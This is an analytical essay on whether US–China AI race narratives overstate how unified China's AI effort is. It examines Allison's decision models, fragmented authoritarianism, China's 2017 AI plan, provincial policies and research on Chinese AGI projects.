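# Do AI Race Narratives Overestimate How Unified the Rival Is?

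## Race narratives and the assumption of a single rival

An AI race narrative is the claim that a country must develop artificial intelligence faster because a rival is trying to get there first. In Washington the rival is nearly always China, and in Beijing it is the United States. Officials and company leaders use the claim to argue for more data centres, lighter regulation, or limits on the sale of advanced chips. The claim predates today's chatbots. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race talk from the risks of an actual race, and warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and governments, including China's, were announcing ambitions to lead the world in AI.

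The version that matters most for policy concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and the superintelligence that some researchers expect soon afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this version the dominance doctrine and reconstructs it from its proponents' writings. They argue, roughly, that AI systems will soon do most of the work of AI research. Progress would then compound, so whoever was ahead would pull further ahead, and even a small lead might be impossible to close. The leader would build weapons, and defences against weapons, that nobody else could match, and could then stop every other AI programme by threat or by force. The proponents conclude that the United States must get there before China does.

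Only the last sentence of that argument requires a country. Before that, the "first actor" could just as well be a company. The conclusion treats the country as a single actor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* did much to popularise the argument, wrote that "China, too, has a clear path to putting up a very serious fight." In his account of how the race might end, the United States offers its adversaries a deal once it is clearly winning, and they negotiate because "they'll know they won't win". For that to work, someone on the other side must know this and be able to make every laboratory in the country keep to the deal.

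Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does the same thing less explicitly. He wrote that AI companies in the United States and other democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail", moving from separate companies to a collective "we". Neither man necessarily believes that China literally has one mind. Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilises, so in 2024 he still regarded a national mobilisation as a future event. But much of the argument's force depends on whether it is accurate to describe China as a single actor.

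### Aim, capability and coherence

The sentence "China is racing to build AGI" combines three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that people in China want AGI and want it first. The second is that they have the chips, money and researchers to build it. The third concerns strategic coherence, the degree to which a country's ministries, regions, firms and laboratories pursue one aim under one plan.

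The evidence on Chinese developers' aims is mixed. *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary from the Brookings Institution, reports that they talk less than American developers about AGI as a turning point in history, with exceptions such as Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba. Most compete instead on getting more out of limited computing power, spreading their models widely, and building AI into cars, phones and robots. Chip shortages and government policy both push them in that direction.

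According to Brookings, DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matches OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. Distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, may explain part of that performance, but Brookings judges that it doesn't explain all of it. V3.2 is still good evidence of what DeepSeek's engineers can do, but it is weak evidence of what any ministry wants and hardly any evidence that DeepSeek, the ministries and the chip factories are working to the same plan. Race narratives often ignore these differences, so when one company in Hangzhou releases a strong model, commentators write that "China" has caught up and intends to win.

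Readers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that there is no serious competitor because Chinese firms undercut and distrust one another. A country can be badly coordinated and still produce the best model in the world.

### Why analysts treat a state as one person

A unitary actor is a state that an analyst treats as a single decision-maker, choosing actions to serve its goals. The philosopher Anthony de Jasay described two ways to model the state in a passage from *The State* (1985), reprinted in Liberty Matters' *How Should the State be Modeled?* (2015). An analyst can treat the state as a machine with no will and explain its movements by studying the people who work the levers. Or the analyst can merge the machine with the people who run it and suppose that it behaves as if it had "a will of its own and a single hierarchy of ends". De Jasay chose the second approach.

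There are good reasons to treat a rival as a single actor. Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist who became the assumption's best-known critic, began by defending it. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) calls it a "productive shorthand" because it turns the activities of thousands of officials into something a person can think about. It also allows predictions, such as that a rival is less likely to choose an option as its disadvantages grow. The economist Thomas Schelling used this kind of reasoning in his work on nuclear deterrence, which holds that no rational government strikes first when each side can retaliate after any first strike. Consistent with this, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union launched a nuclear first strike during the Cold War.

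Deterrence is a favourable case for the assumption of a single rival, however. Nearly every official in a government would agree on whether to invite nuclear retaliation, so it matters little which of them decides. A national AI effort consists of many smaller decisions about budgets, chips, hiring and products, made over years by people with different interests.

Analysts who assume a single rival also tend to infer that anything a nation does must serve a goal, which they then try to identify. Allison's example was the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which was building missile defences while seeming to seek better relations with the United States. Journalists and President Johnson found this paradoxical, but it is a paradox only to someone who assumes that a single mind made both choices. More recently, after the American government relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese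 government restricted imports of it to favour domestic chipmakers, as Brookings notes. An analyst who is sure that "China" puts AGI first has to find a hidden strategy in this, but the restriction is much easier to explain if several agencies are pursuing several goals.

### Allison's three models

In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison explained that decision in three ways, first in the 1968 paper and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He argued that analysts rely on a model, whether they know it or not, and that the model determines which facts they look for.

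He illustrated it with chess. An observer who sees the moves on a screen, but not who makes them, would naturally guess that one player is following one strategy. After several games, the observer might notice that the pieces move in fixed routines, as if separate organisations each controlled a few of them. Or a rook might make a move that loses its own side a knight and gains the team nothing, but makes the rook the chief guardian of the palace. That would suggest several players bargaining over a shared set of pieces. Outsiders watching a foreign government are in much the same position, and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that they tend to see more planning than there is.

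Each of Allison's models gives a different reading of a government announcing a national AI plan, as China's did in 2017.

Model I, the rational actor, is the strict form of the unitary actor, with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of the consequences. It explains the 1962 blockade of Cuba as the best of six options. Doing nothing and diplomacy were too weak, a secret approach to Fidel Castro was useless because the missiles belonged to the Soviet Union, and an invasion or air strike risked a wider war. A blockade was firm and left the next move to Moscow. An analyst who reads the AI plan this way treats its targets as the nation's goals and its programmes as the means of reaching them. If the plan names a year for world leadership, the analyst expects money and people to be directed towards that target.

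In Model II, organizational process, leaders head large organisations that run on routine, so what a government does today will look much like what its agencies did yesterday. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether the Air Force could destroy the missiles in a small, precise strike. The Air Force already had plans for dealing with Castro, and it offered a bombardment of up to 500 sorties. It had classed the missiles as "mobile", so it would not promise to hit them all. Civilian experts later worked out that moving them took six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade. A Model II reader of the AI plan asks which office drafted it and what that office was doing before. Much of the text may be existing research programmes under a new heading, and the best forecast of next year's spending is this year's, slightly adjusted.

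In Model III, bureaucratic politics, the leadership itself is divided. Officials with different jobs, beliefs and obligations bargain with one another, and the result is often something that none of them intended. Allison partly attributed the late discovery of the missiles to this kind of politics. Kennedy had publicly denied that there were offensive weapons in Cuba. The director of the CIA, John McCone, suspected otherwise and sent telegrams saying so while on his honeymoon, but his deputy knew how coolly the president had received the idea and was reluctant to pass them on. Read this way, the AI plan is a settlement among a science ministry that wanted research grants, an industry ministry that wanted factories, and security officials who wanted control over data. Allison observed that officials usually need vague wording to reach agreement, even though carrying out the decision requires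 clear wording. So a Model III analyst expects a plan vague enough for everybody to sign and for provinces and firms to interpret to suit themselves.

Only a Model I reader can treat the plan as proof of both the rival's aim and its coherence. Readers using the other two models treat an announcement as the start of their inquiry.

### The case against Allison

The political scientist Stephen Krasner thought this account excused leaders from responsibility. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), he argued that the president chooses the people who head the agencies, decides whose advice he hears and can dismiss anyone who strays too far. Agencies can act on their own only where he isn't paying attention. Krasner also disputed the facts. Allison's slogan was that where officials stand depends on where they sit, yet in 1962 the Secretary of Defense was among the more cautious officials, and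 two of the most influential advisers, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, had no agency to defend. Allison had blamed rivalry between the CIA and the Air Force for a ten-day delay in the flight that found the missiles. Krasner attributed five of those days to engine failure and bad weather.

Much of this is persuasive, but Krasner himself conceded that Allison was more convincing on how a government carries out its decisions, which matters most for a long programme. Kennedy gave the blockade nearly all his time, yet the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before he and his advisers knew of any contact with Soviet ships. If a leader cannot fully control a few dozen vessels for two weeks, it would be surprising if one could control an AI industry for ten years. Krasner's argument still supplies a useful test, which is whether a government is most coherent on the matters its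 top leader watches personally.

Bendor and Hammond (1992) raise more technical objections in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. They found it hard to tell what Models II and III assume, or even whether the two are distinct. Model III includes so many influences, down to the players' personalities, that almost any outcome would fit it. Model I, by contrast, is too simple. Allison gave it little more than a single decision-maker with full information, who does not have to work out how an opponent will respond, so comparing it with the other models was not a fair test.

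In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Two perfectly unified governments could likewise race each other while each wished that neither would. So even if China were a unitary actor, its racing would not prove that it wanted a race.

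Bendor and Hammond also deny that division makes an organisation weak. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it set several teams to work separately on the same key component. If each of *n* independent teams succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each team has a 30 per cent chance, for example, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 per cent. A country whose AI companies duplicate one another's work may therefore be a stronger competitor than its disorder suggests. But the formula holds only for independent teams, so it does not apply to laboratories that all depend on the same scarce chips.

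They add a possibility that the argument over rivals tends to miss. A rival could be a group of people who all want the same thing but fail to coordinate because each sees only part of the situation. This falls between a single actor and a crowd with conflicting goals. For example, Chinese officials could agree entirely on the importance of AI and still fund the same thing twenty times.

Allison had called his third model a tentative formalisation from the start, and he and the historian Philip Zelikow revised the book in 1999. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought that the new edition left some of the original conceptual problems unsolved. The best defence of the models is that, although they work poorly as theories for making predictions, they work rather well as a list of things to check before writing that a country "decided"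 something. Despite their criticism, Bendor and Hammond credit Allison with teaching a generation of scholars to compare rival explanations.

Models based on Washington may not apply to a one-party state, though Allison believed they did. He sketched a Soviet version in which every leader's position was insecure and policy disputes were also struggles for power. Krasner's objection may be stronger in Beijing's case, since the party leadership controls more appointments than an American president does. In Bendor and Hammond's account, a president must bargain with his subordinates when they have powerful allies outside the executive, chiefly in Congress, and may lose influence when they know things he does not. China has no independent legislature to supply such allies, but the gap in knowledge remains, because a provincial government or a laboratory knows far better than the central leadership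 how it is spending its money.

### The companies, and three views of them

As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public frontier models, meaning models among the most capable that exist at the time. Meta and xAI, also American companies, compete with them. The best-known Chinese developers include the companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and ByteDance. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but they lead among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

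Observers of China disagree about how far the state controls those companies. Some think the party-state directs a single national AI effort, which private firms serve when it matters. Others see firms, ministries and local governments pursuing their own interests rather than a single Chinese competitor. A third group thinks the central government chooses the direction and lets companies and provinces compete to get there, stepping in when the competition becomes wasteful or a firm becomes too independent. The three views differ on who decides what a Chinese lab tries to build, whether the leadership can move chips, money and researchers between firms at will, and what happens when a company's commercial interests conflict with the plan.

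## The view that China directs one national AI effort

People who believe that China directs one national AI effort can cite much public evidence. The government has a plan to lead the world in AI, the Communist Party has spent a decade tightening its control over science, the law obliges companies to help the security services, and state-funded laboratories say they want to build AGI. Some observers conclude that China already runs a coordinated programme. Others think only that Beijing could create one quickly, a view that is easier to defend and would worry an American planner almost as much.

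### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan has three steps, according to *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English. By 2020 Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and support a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 researchers were to make major breakthroughs in theory, some Chinese technologies were to lead the world, and the core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to lead in theory, technology and applications, have a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation.

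People who think China directs a single AI effort can quote the plan's basic principles, which include using "the advantages of the socialist system to concentrate forces to do major undertakings". Chinese officials use that phrase for centrally run projects such as the atomic bomb. But the next principle, headed "Market-Dominant", tells officials to follow market rules and give weight to companies' own choice of technical approach. The plan's three steps concern scientific standing and the size of the industry, and none mentions AGI.

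The plan did lead the bureaucracy to act. Five months later, the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan to follow it up, according to DigiChina's *Translation*. But Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng has also disputed that the plan was a top-down command.

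A better reason to take the plan seriously is that some earlier ones worked. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the relationship and recommend laws, makes this case in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It places the AI plan in a line of state programmes that runs from the atomic bomb, tested in 1964, to Made in China 2025, an industrial policy covering ten sectors. The *South China Morning Post* claimed in 2024 that China had met or exceeded 86 per cent of the Made in China targets. Many of those targets were market shares in products such as electric cars, batteries and industrial robots, where a government can subsidise factories and guarantee customers. Subsidies may well produce a trillion-yuan AI industry too, but they are a less reliable way to get a scientific breakthrough by a given year.

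### Party control and the power to compel

Before Xi Jinping, China deliberately spread its research across hundreds of public laboratories and local development zones so that regions could experiment. Xi's government considered the resulting system fragmented. According to the USCC, the government began moving money in 2016 from weaker institutions to stronger ones that the party controls more directly. In March 2023 it announced a new Central Commission on Science and Technology, a party body that would make decisions previously left to the science ministry. These reforms are good evidence that Xi wants a more coherent system, and evidence that he did not think he had one as recently as 2023.

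The state has a lot of money to steer with. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2023 that government-related sources, counting tax incentives and off-budget funds, provided about 60 per cent of the financing for Chinese science and technology. The third phase of the national semiconductor fund raised $47.5 billion in 2024. By June 2024, the government had invested about $6.2 billion in a separate programme to build data centres in the energy-rich western provinces, and other investors had put in more than $28 billion. Government guidance funds mix state and private capital, but researchers quoted by the USCC found that most fell short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucratic constraints and incompetent managers.

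Careers may matter as much as money. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) argues that ambitious officials and executives rise by showing that they serve Xi's priorities. Williams's best example is Moutai, a liquor company controlled by the province of Guizhou. Moutai has set up two funds to invest in semiconductors and biotechnology, which a distiller would be unlikely to do for purely commercial reasons. But Williams also describes a leadership that depends on local governments, which supplied two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022. He thinks falling property and tax revenue now threatens that arrangement. He claims that cities and companies are already aligned with the leadership's aims, but not that the leadership directs what they do.

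Beyond offering incentives, the state can legally compel companies to help it. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to give technical help to the police and the security services. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian resources once it declares a mobilisation. The cyberspace regulator routinely uses its power over chatbots, since a company must pass its security review before offering one to the public. The USCC reports that companies must prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party.

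None of these laws specifies what a company must research, and it is easier to make a company hand something over than to make it invent something. But a government that can take a finished model does not need to have directed the work. If DeepSeek and Alibaba competed bitterly and one of them built AGI, the party could still demand a copy. This seems the best reason to treat China as a single actor, and the state shareholdings and travel limits of 2026 suggest that Beijing is willing to use its powers over its companies. However, the argument concerns the end of the race and gives no reason to believe that Chinese laboratories are sharing chips or discoveries now.

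*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, makes the stronger claim that China's effort is already unified. It describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while Beijing expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. The article concludes that the party-state considers AGI attainable and necessary, based partly on the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model and a statement by Alibaba's Eddie Wu that AGI is a certainty. But what two companies say and do is evidence of the party's view only if they speak for the party, which is the point in dispute.

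### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces so that both benefit. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became chair of a new party commission to oversee it. China's AI plan of that year calls for converting military research to civilian use and civilian research to military use. Many American officials have concluded that there is no real difference between a Chinese AI company and a military supplier, so that any Chinese lead in commercial AI would also be a military lead.

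Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai disputed this view in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. They argued that American discussion often treated the strategy's goals as if China had already reached them. State-owned conglomerates dominated Chinese defence work, and private companies struggled to enter the field. They described the strategy as partly an attempt to copy the Pentagon's existing ties with American universities and companies. The Chinese government would not have needed such a campaign if it already commanded the private sector.

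Those who take fusion more seriously reply that it has advanced since then and can matter without being efficient. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found that state-owned defence groups remained prominent, but that civilian universities and newer companies with no declared state ownership had won contracts too. The military needs only a few capable suppliers, and it can fall back on the intelligence and mobilisation laws.

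The reply refutes the view that Chinese AI companies are purely civilian. It gives weaker support to the idea of one national effort, because buying from a company is different from directing it. American AI companies also sell to the Pentagon, and hardly anybody infers that they all follow one plan.

### Georgetown's studies of Chinese AGI research

The most detailed evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI comes from a small group at CSET led by William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China. The group reads what Chinese institutions publish in Chinese, including city government notices, local newspapers, grant guidelines and laboratories' websites. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) used such material to describe two projects in Wuhan that they believe are the start of a national programme.

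The first began in May 2021, when the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform to bring AI into the city's industry and research. It relies on a large model called Zidong Taichu, which its developers say should lead to AGI. The second began in November 2022, when Peking University led the creation of an institute in the same zone. Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu's group is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which software agents stand in for people. Officials could use it to test policies and get early warning of trouble. Zhu thinks AI must act in an environment and learn from the results to reach general intelligence, an idea known as embodiment.

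Hannas and colleagues describe the institutions behind the two projects as China's two largest state-funded blocs of AGI research. The simulator's developers say they have finished its basic platform, and an October 2024 forum in Wuhan brought the industrial and social projects together. China has tested at least two other technologies in Wuhan that it later meant to deploy nationally, so Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend this project if it goes well. This is a prediction about government action, although elsewhere they describe AGI as an existing national goal.

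The Wuhan study is part of a larger argument that China is pursuing several routes to AGI at once. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), by the same group at CSET, collects the doubts of senior Chinese scientists about relying on large models alone. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, had praised China for putting AI to practical use while Americans chased AGI. In a short reply, the CSET group answered that China does both. It funds large models alongside brain-inspired AI, embodied AI, and hybrids that connect computers to brains. The size of China's largest models is therefore an incomplete measure of its interest in AGI.

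*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces official support for embodied AI through government documents. Beijing's city government backed it in May 2023, and the national industry ministry published guidance on humanoid robots that November. In March 2025 the premier's annual report mentioned embodied intelligence for the first time, and about ten provinces and cities included it or intelligent robots in their own reports. A national guide that grades embodied intelligence in stages has AGI as the highest. The paper calls this "a sustained national effort". The documents show that officials at several levels agree on a direction. They also show Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hefei, Nanjing, Chengdu and other cities opening their own robotics centres, but policy documents cannot show whether those centres divide the work between them or duplicate it.

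The largest gap in the Wuhan study is that it gives no budget for either project, though it gives figures for computing capacity and numbers of companies. The computing figures are modest. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts Zidong Taichu, had 400 petaflops in September 2024 and served some 300 companies. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and one Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly one petaflop in the number format common in AI training, so the centre had about as much computing power as 400 H100s. The USCC reported that year that OpenAI, Google and Meta were building with tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Hannas's group would answer that embodied AI is attractive because it needs less data, and that DeepSeek has shown how much a laboratory can do with limited computing power. Both are fair points, but they make it harder to tell a serious national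 bid for AGI from an ordinary city development project with an ambitious name.

The evidence of central command is weaker still. The study does not identify anyone in Beijing who runs both blocs or could order them to merge. It relies on a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of research, to show that the central government backs the simulator. The quoted passage invites proposals on realistic simulations with many agents and does not mention Wuhan. A government unsure which approach will work might well fund both blocs, just as the US Navy set several teams to work on one Polaris component. But two groups of scientists lobbying for different theories would look much the same from outside.

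Translation adds a further difficulty, because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, meaning models that handle many tasks. Hannas and colleagues translate it as "General Artificial Intelligence" in the name of the Wuhan platform and as "AGI" in the description of its purpose. Scientists such as Zhu clearly mean something close to human intelligence, but a city official who uses the term in a subsidy notice may not mean that.

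The consultancy Sinolytics says in *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) that China has not officially made AGI a national goal, although the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, discussed AGI in April 2023. The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing AGI. Resolving this disagreement about China's aim would not show how coherent its effort is. Hannas and his co-authors acknowledge in their study of embodied AI that a few analysts reading open literature get only "a fractional view" of China's progress, and that embodiment will not lead to AGI automatically.

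### How the claim reached Washington

Unlike the CSET group, Aschenbrenner was writing about a mobilisation still to come. In *Situational Awareness* he says the party could then compete by building more than the United States and stealing the algorithms. He thinks China could build more because in ten years it added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has, and he expects power to limit the largest training clusters more than chips will. He also believes American laboratories are so poorly guarded that Chinese spies could easily get what they need.

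Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the party's intentions, and that the government might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation. He thinks it would be reckless to count on either. This is a reasonable precaution, and evidence that Chinese firms are at odds today does not refute it, because his argument depends on how fast the party could unite them. He supports that part of the argument with an analogy to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was competing hard a year and a half later. But Google has one chief executive who can reassign its engineers and computers. The analogy shows how quickly a unified organisation can change course, and Aschenbrenner still needed to show that China would behave like one.

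In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the USCC formally recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. The recommendation resembles Aschenbrenner's argument, but this does not show that he inspired it. The chapter draws on experts, open sources and a hearing the commission held in February 2024, before his essays came out.

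The chapter discusses Chinese ambition and party control at length, so it clearly asserts that there is some central direction today. But the AI industry it describes is much less unified. It counts about 50 Chinese companies developing models, and reports a complaint by Robin Li, the head of Baidu, that the country has too many of them and so wastes computing power. It also warns that censorship may hold the models back. The recommendation does not say that China has its own Manhattan Project, and strictly speaking does not depend on China having one. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, which is a reason to hurry whoever the competitor is.

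The commission's emphasis has since moved. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a single federal agency for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March, attributes China's advantage to open models and to the data its factories generate as they use those models. By that account, China could gain a great deal from AI without any race to AGI, and even if limits on chip sales held back the training of its largest models.

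Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, made a different argument in June 2025. He told the House select committee on competition with China that the United States is in two races. One is for commercial, military and political advantage, and he wanted America to win it by protecting its technology and building faster. The other is the race to superintelligence. He thought no country could win that race and the most anyone could do was survive it, so he proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a deal, if each side could verify that the other was complying.

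Beall does not have to assume that China is unified today. In his second race, the danger is the same whether a Chinese company builds superintelligence on the party's orders or against its wishes, and an American company could cause it just as easily. But his remedy, like the deal that Aschenbrenner imagined, depends on the party being able to make every Chinese laboratory keep the party's promises, which is a power that Aschenbrenner fears.

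## The view that there is no single Chinese competitor

Political scientists who interviewed Chinese officials found that the party's leaders in the 1980s had trouble getting even their own bureaucracy to do what they wanted. Researchers who have since studied Chinese AI report much the same, and some conclude that the single competitor in American race narratives does not exist.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

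Fragmented authoritarianism is the view that policy in China's one-party state emerges from bargaining among ministries, provinces and enterprises. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg (1990), in *Policy Making in China*, based the idea mainly on the energy sector, where separate ministries ran petroleum, coal and electric power and planning commissions tried to coordinate them. Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, brought together studies of other parts of the government to see how widely the idea applied.

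Ministries and provinces bargain because they have the same rank in the Chinese system, so neither can give the other orders. A ministry that wants to build a power station needs the province's agreement, and often that of several other bodies it cannot command. Any of them can block the project, so each can ask for something in return for agreeing. The economic reforms of the late 1970s and 1980s increased their bargaining power. Local governments gained income outside the central budget, which they could spend on their own priorities. Leaders also punished fewer people for backing proposals that lost, so officials argued harder for theirs.

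Central leaders who need many people's cooperation often settle for a slogan. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) argues that they keep slogans vague on purpose. A detailed order would suit some provinces and hurt others, but almost any province can support "developing AI", because its officials can interpret the phrase to cover what they already wanted to do. To a foreign observer, 31 provincial governments repeating the same phrase look like a concerted national effort.

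Leaders lose some control when their policies are vague. Melanie Manion studied the retirement of elderly officials for a chapter in Lieberthal and Lampton's book. She found that administrators treated an ambivalent policy much as if there were no policy. They were far more likely to obey when their orders were clear and detailed and did not conflict with other instructions.

Lieberthal saw limits to the idea. Foreign scholars had mostly interviewed people in the economic bureaucracies, and rarely anyone above the rank of vice-minister. They found the worst fragmentation between the ministries and the provinces. Above that level, a few leaders held extraordinary power, and no law stopped them from changing everyone else's authority. Researchers also saw much less bargaining over personnel, education and the armed forces, where the need for modern weapons seems to have strengthened central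 control over research and testing. Lieberthal concluded that officials are most likely to bargain when there is something tangible to divide, each side needs the other, and the rules are unclear.

Subsidies and land for AI companies fit that description well. A secret laboratory under the party's military commission would probably leave much less to bargain over. The theory is therefore a good guide to China's commercial AI industry, but a weaker guide to what would happen if the leadership declared AGI a military emergency, the case that worries Aschenbrenner. Some scholars do extend the theory to security. In *a political give and take*, an interview published by the Beijing business school CKGSB, one of them describes Chinese foreign and security policy as the result of constant bargaining, lobbying and even defiance.

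### Local plans under a national heading

Using a 2018 report by the Chinese firm Yiou, Zeng found that 14 provinces had issued 20 AI plans before the State Council announced the national plan in July 2017. Ten provinces issued 11 plans in 2015, and seven issued nine in 2016. Zeng used these dates to test the usual account of the 2017 plan, in which Beijing gave an order and the provinces obeyed.

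All 14 published more plans afterwards, and many of these continued the earlier ones with small changes. Zeng calls this "old wine in a new bottle". A province could relabel an existing project as a response to Beijing's call and collect central money for work it was already doing. Zeng concludes that the central government raised a set of local initiatives to national level. It had made policy this way before. Cities such as Wuxi offered incentives to bring skilled Chinese emigrants home, other cities copied them, and the government later made the practice a national programme.

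The dates support a weaker conclusion than Zeng's, however. In 2015 the central government published Made in China 2025, which promoted intelligent manufacturing. It also issued an "Internet Plus" plan that year, which listed AI among 11 emerging industries (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, 2024). Zeng's example of a province that moved early is Guangdong, whose February 2016 plan concerns intelligent manufacturing. Its officials may well have been following Beijing's 2015 documents. The count shows that the provinces did not wait for the 2017 plan, but it doesn't show that they acted without prompting.

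The provinces' targets are better evidence that nobody was coordinating the provinces. The national target for the core AI industry in 2020 was 150 billion yuan, but Zeng added up the targets of 11 provinces and got 344 billion. The targets of Shanghai and Sichuan alone were enough to meet the national figure. Khanal and colleagues, who included more provinces, got 432 billion. Most forecasts of the industry's size in 2020 were well below 150 billion. The provincial targets are what one would expect from governors who wanted to impress Beijing and investors, not from a planner dividing a national goal among the provinces.

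The provinces also competed for the same people and companies. They offered similar tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies, and in 2018 at least eight local governments held AI conferences and tried to attract the same famous entrepreneurs. Many firms took advantage of this. Zeng cites a 2018 Deloitte report that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fakes, set up to collect state money. The figure is too loose to treat as a measurement, but it fits with what followed. In 2019, two years after the state made AI a national priority, investment in Chinese AI fell by about a third and 336 technology start-ups closed.

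In Beijing, four central agencies also fought over who should run AI policy: the economic planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the cyberspace regulator. The 2017 plan placed its implementation office in the science ministry, which gave that ministry influence over research that others had guided. One analyst whom Zeng cites read the whole plan as the ministry's attempt to assert its power. This is the kind of motive that Allison's model of bureaucratic politics emphasizes, but one analyst's interpretation does not establish it.

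Zeng accepted that China's leadership thinks about AI in terms of great-power competition, and he quoted Xi saying that China must keep the core technologies "firmly in our own hands". But he argued that the people who carry out the policy have other aims. He also argued that foreigners had vastly exaggerated China's progress in AI and the threat it posed. That claim has held up badly, because Chinese companies have since come close to the best American ones, and they did so within the disorderly system Zeng described.

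### What provinces want from AI

To look more closely at provincial motives, Khanal and colleagues collected 580 AI policy documents that provincial governments issued between 2017 and 2022 and compared the main provincial plans with the national one. The State Council's plan mentions international competition or similar terms 14 times and national security eight times. The provincial plans together mention them 11 and four times. Several governments, including those of Beijing and Shanghai, did not use these terms at all. Officials in Anhui did write about competition, but with other provinces, some of which already had AI plans.

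Word counts are weak evidence of disunity, though, because a province has no foreign ministry and its planners would have little reason to discuss national security even if they agreed with Xi about everything. Different motives matter if they lead officials to do different things, and in one respect they did. The central plan identified basic theory and core algorithms as major weaknesses of Chinese AI, while provincial planners wrote mostly about services, applications and enterprises, because basic research takes years and its benefits rarely stay in the province that paid for it.

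Guangxi, a relatively poor region bordering Vietnam, shows how far local aims can shape a policy that looks national. By 2022 it had introduced more AI policies than most richer provinces. Its leaders wanted to use AI to build trade with Southeast Asia, so they started a regional AI summit in 2019 and worked with Huawei on an innovation centre. This is compatible with Beijing's wish for Chinese technology to spread abroad, but it has little to do with racing the United States.

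A province's quick response to the central government may also reveal little about its effort. Richer and more capable provinces tended to take longer to produce a plan. The city of Beijing waited until May 2023, and seven provinces and regions had still not issued a plan by then. Khanal and colleagues suggest that some of the quicker governments copied the central text to show loyalty, while others took time to adapt it. If so, counting the provinces that responded within a year would have measured loyalty more than effort.

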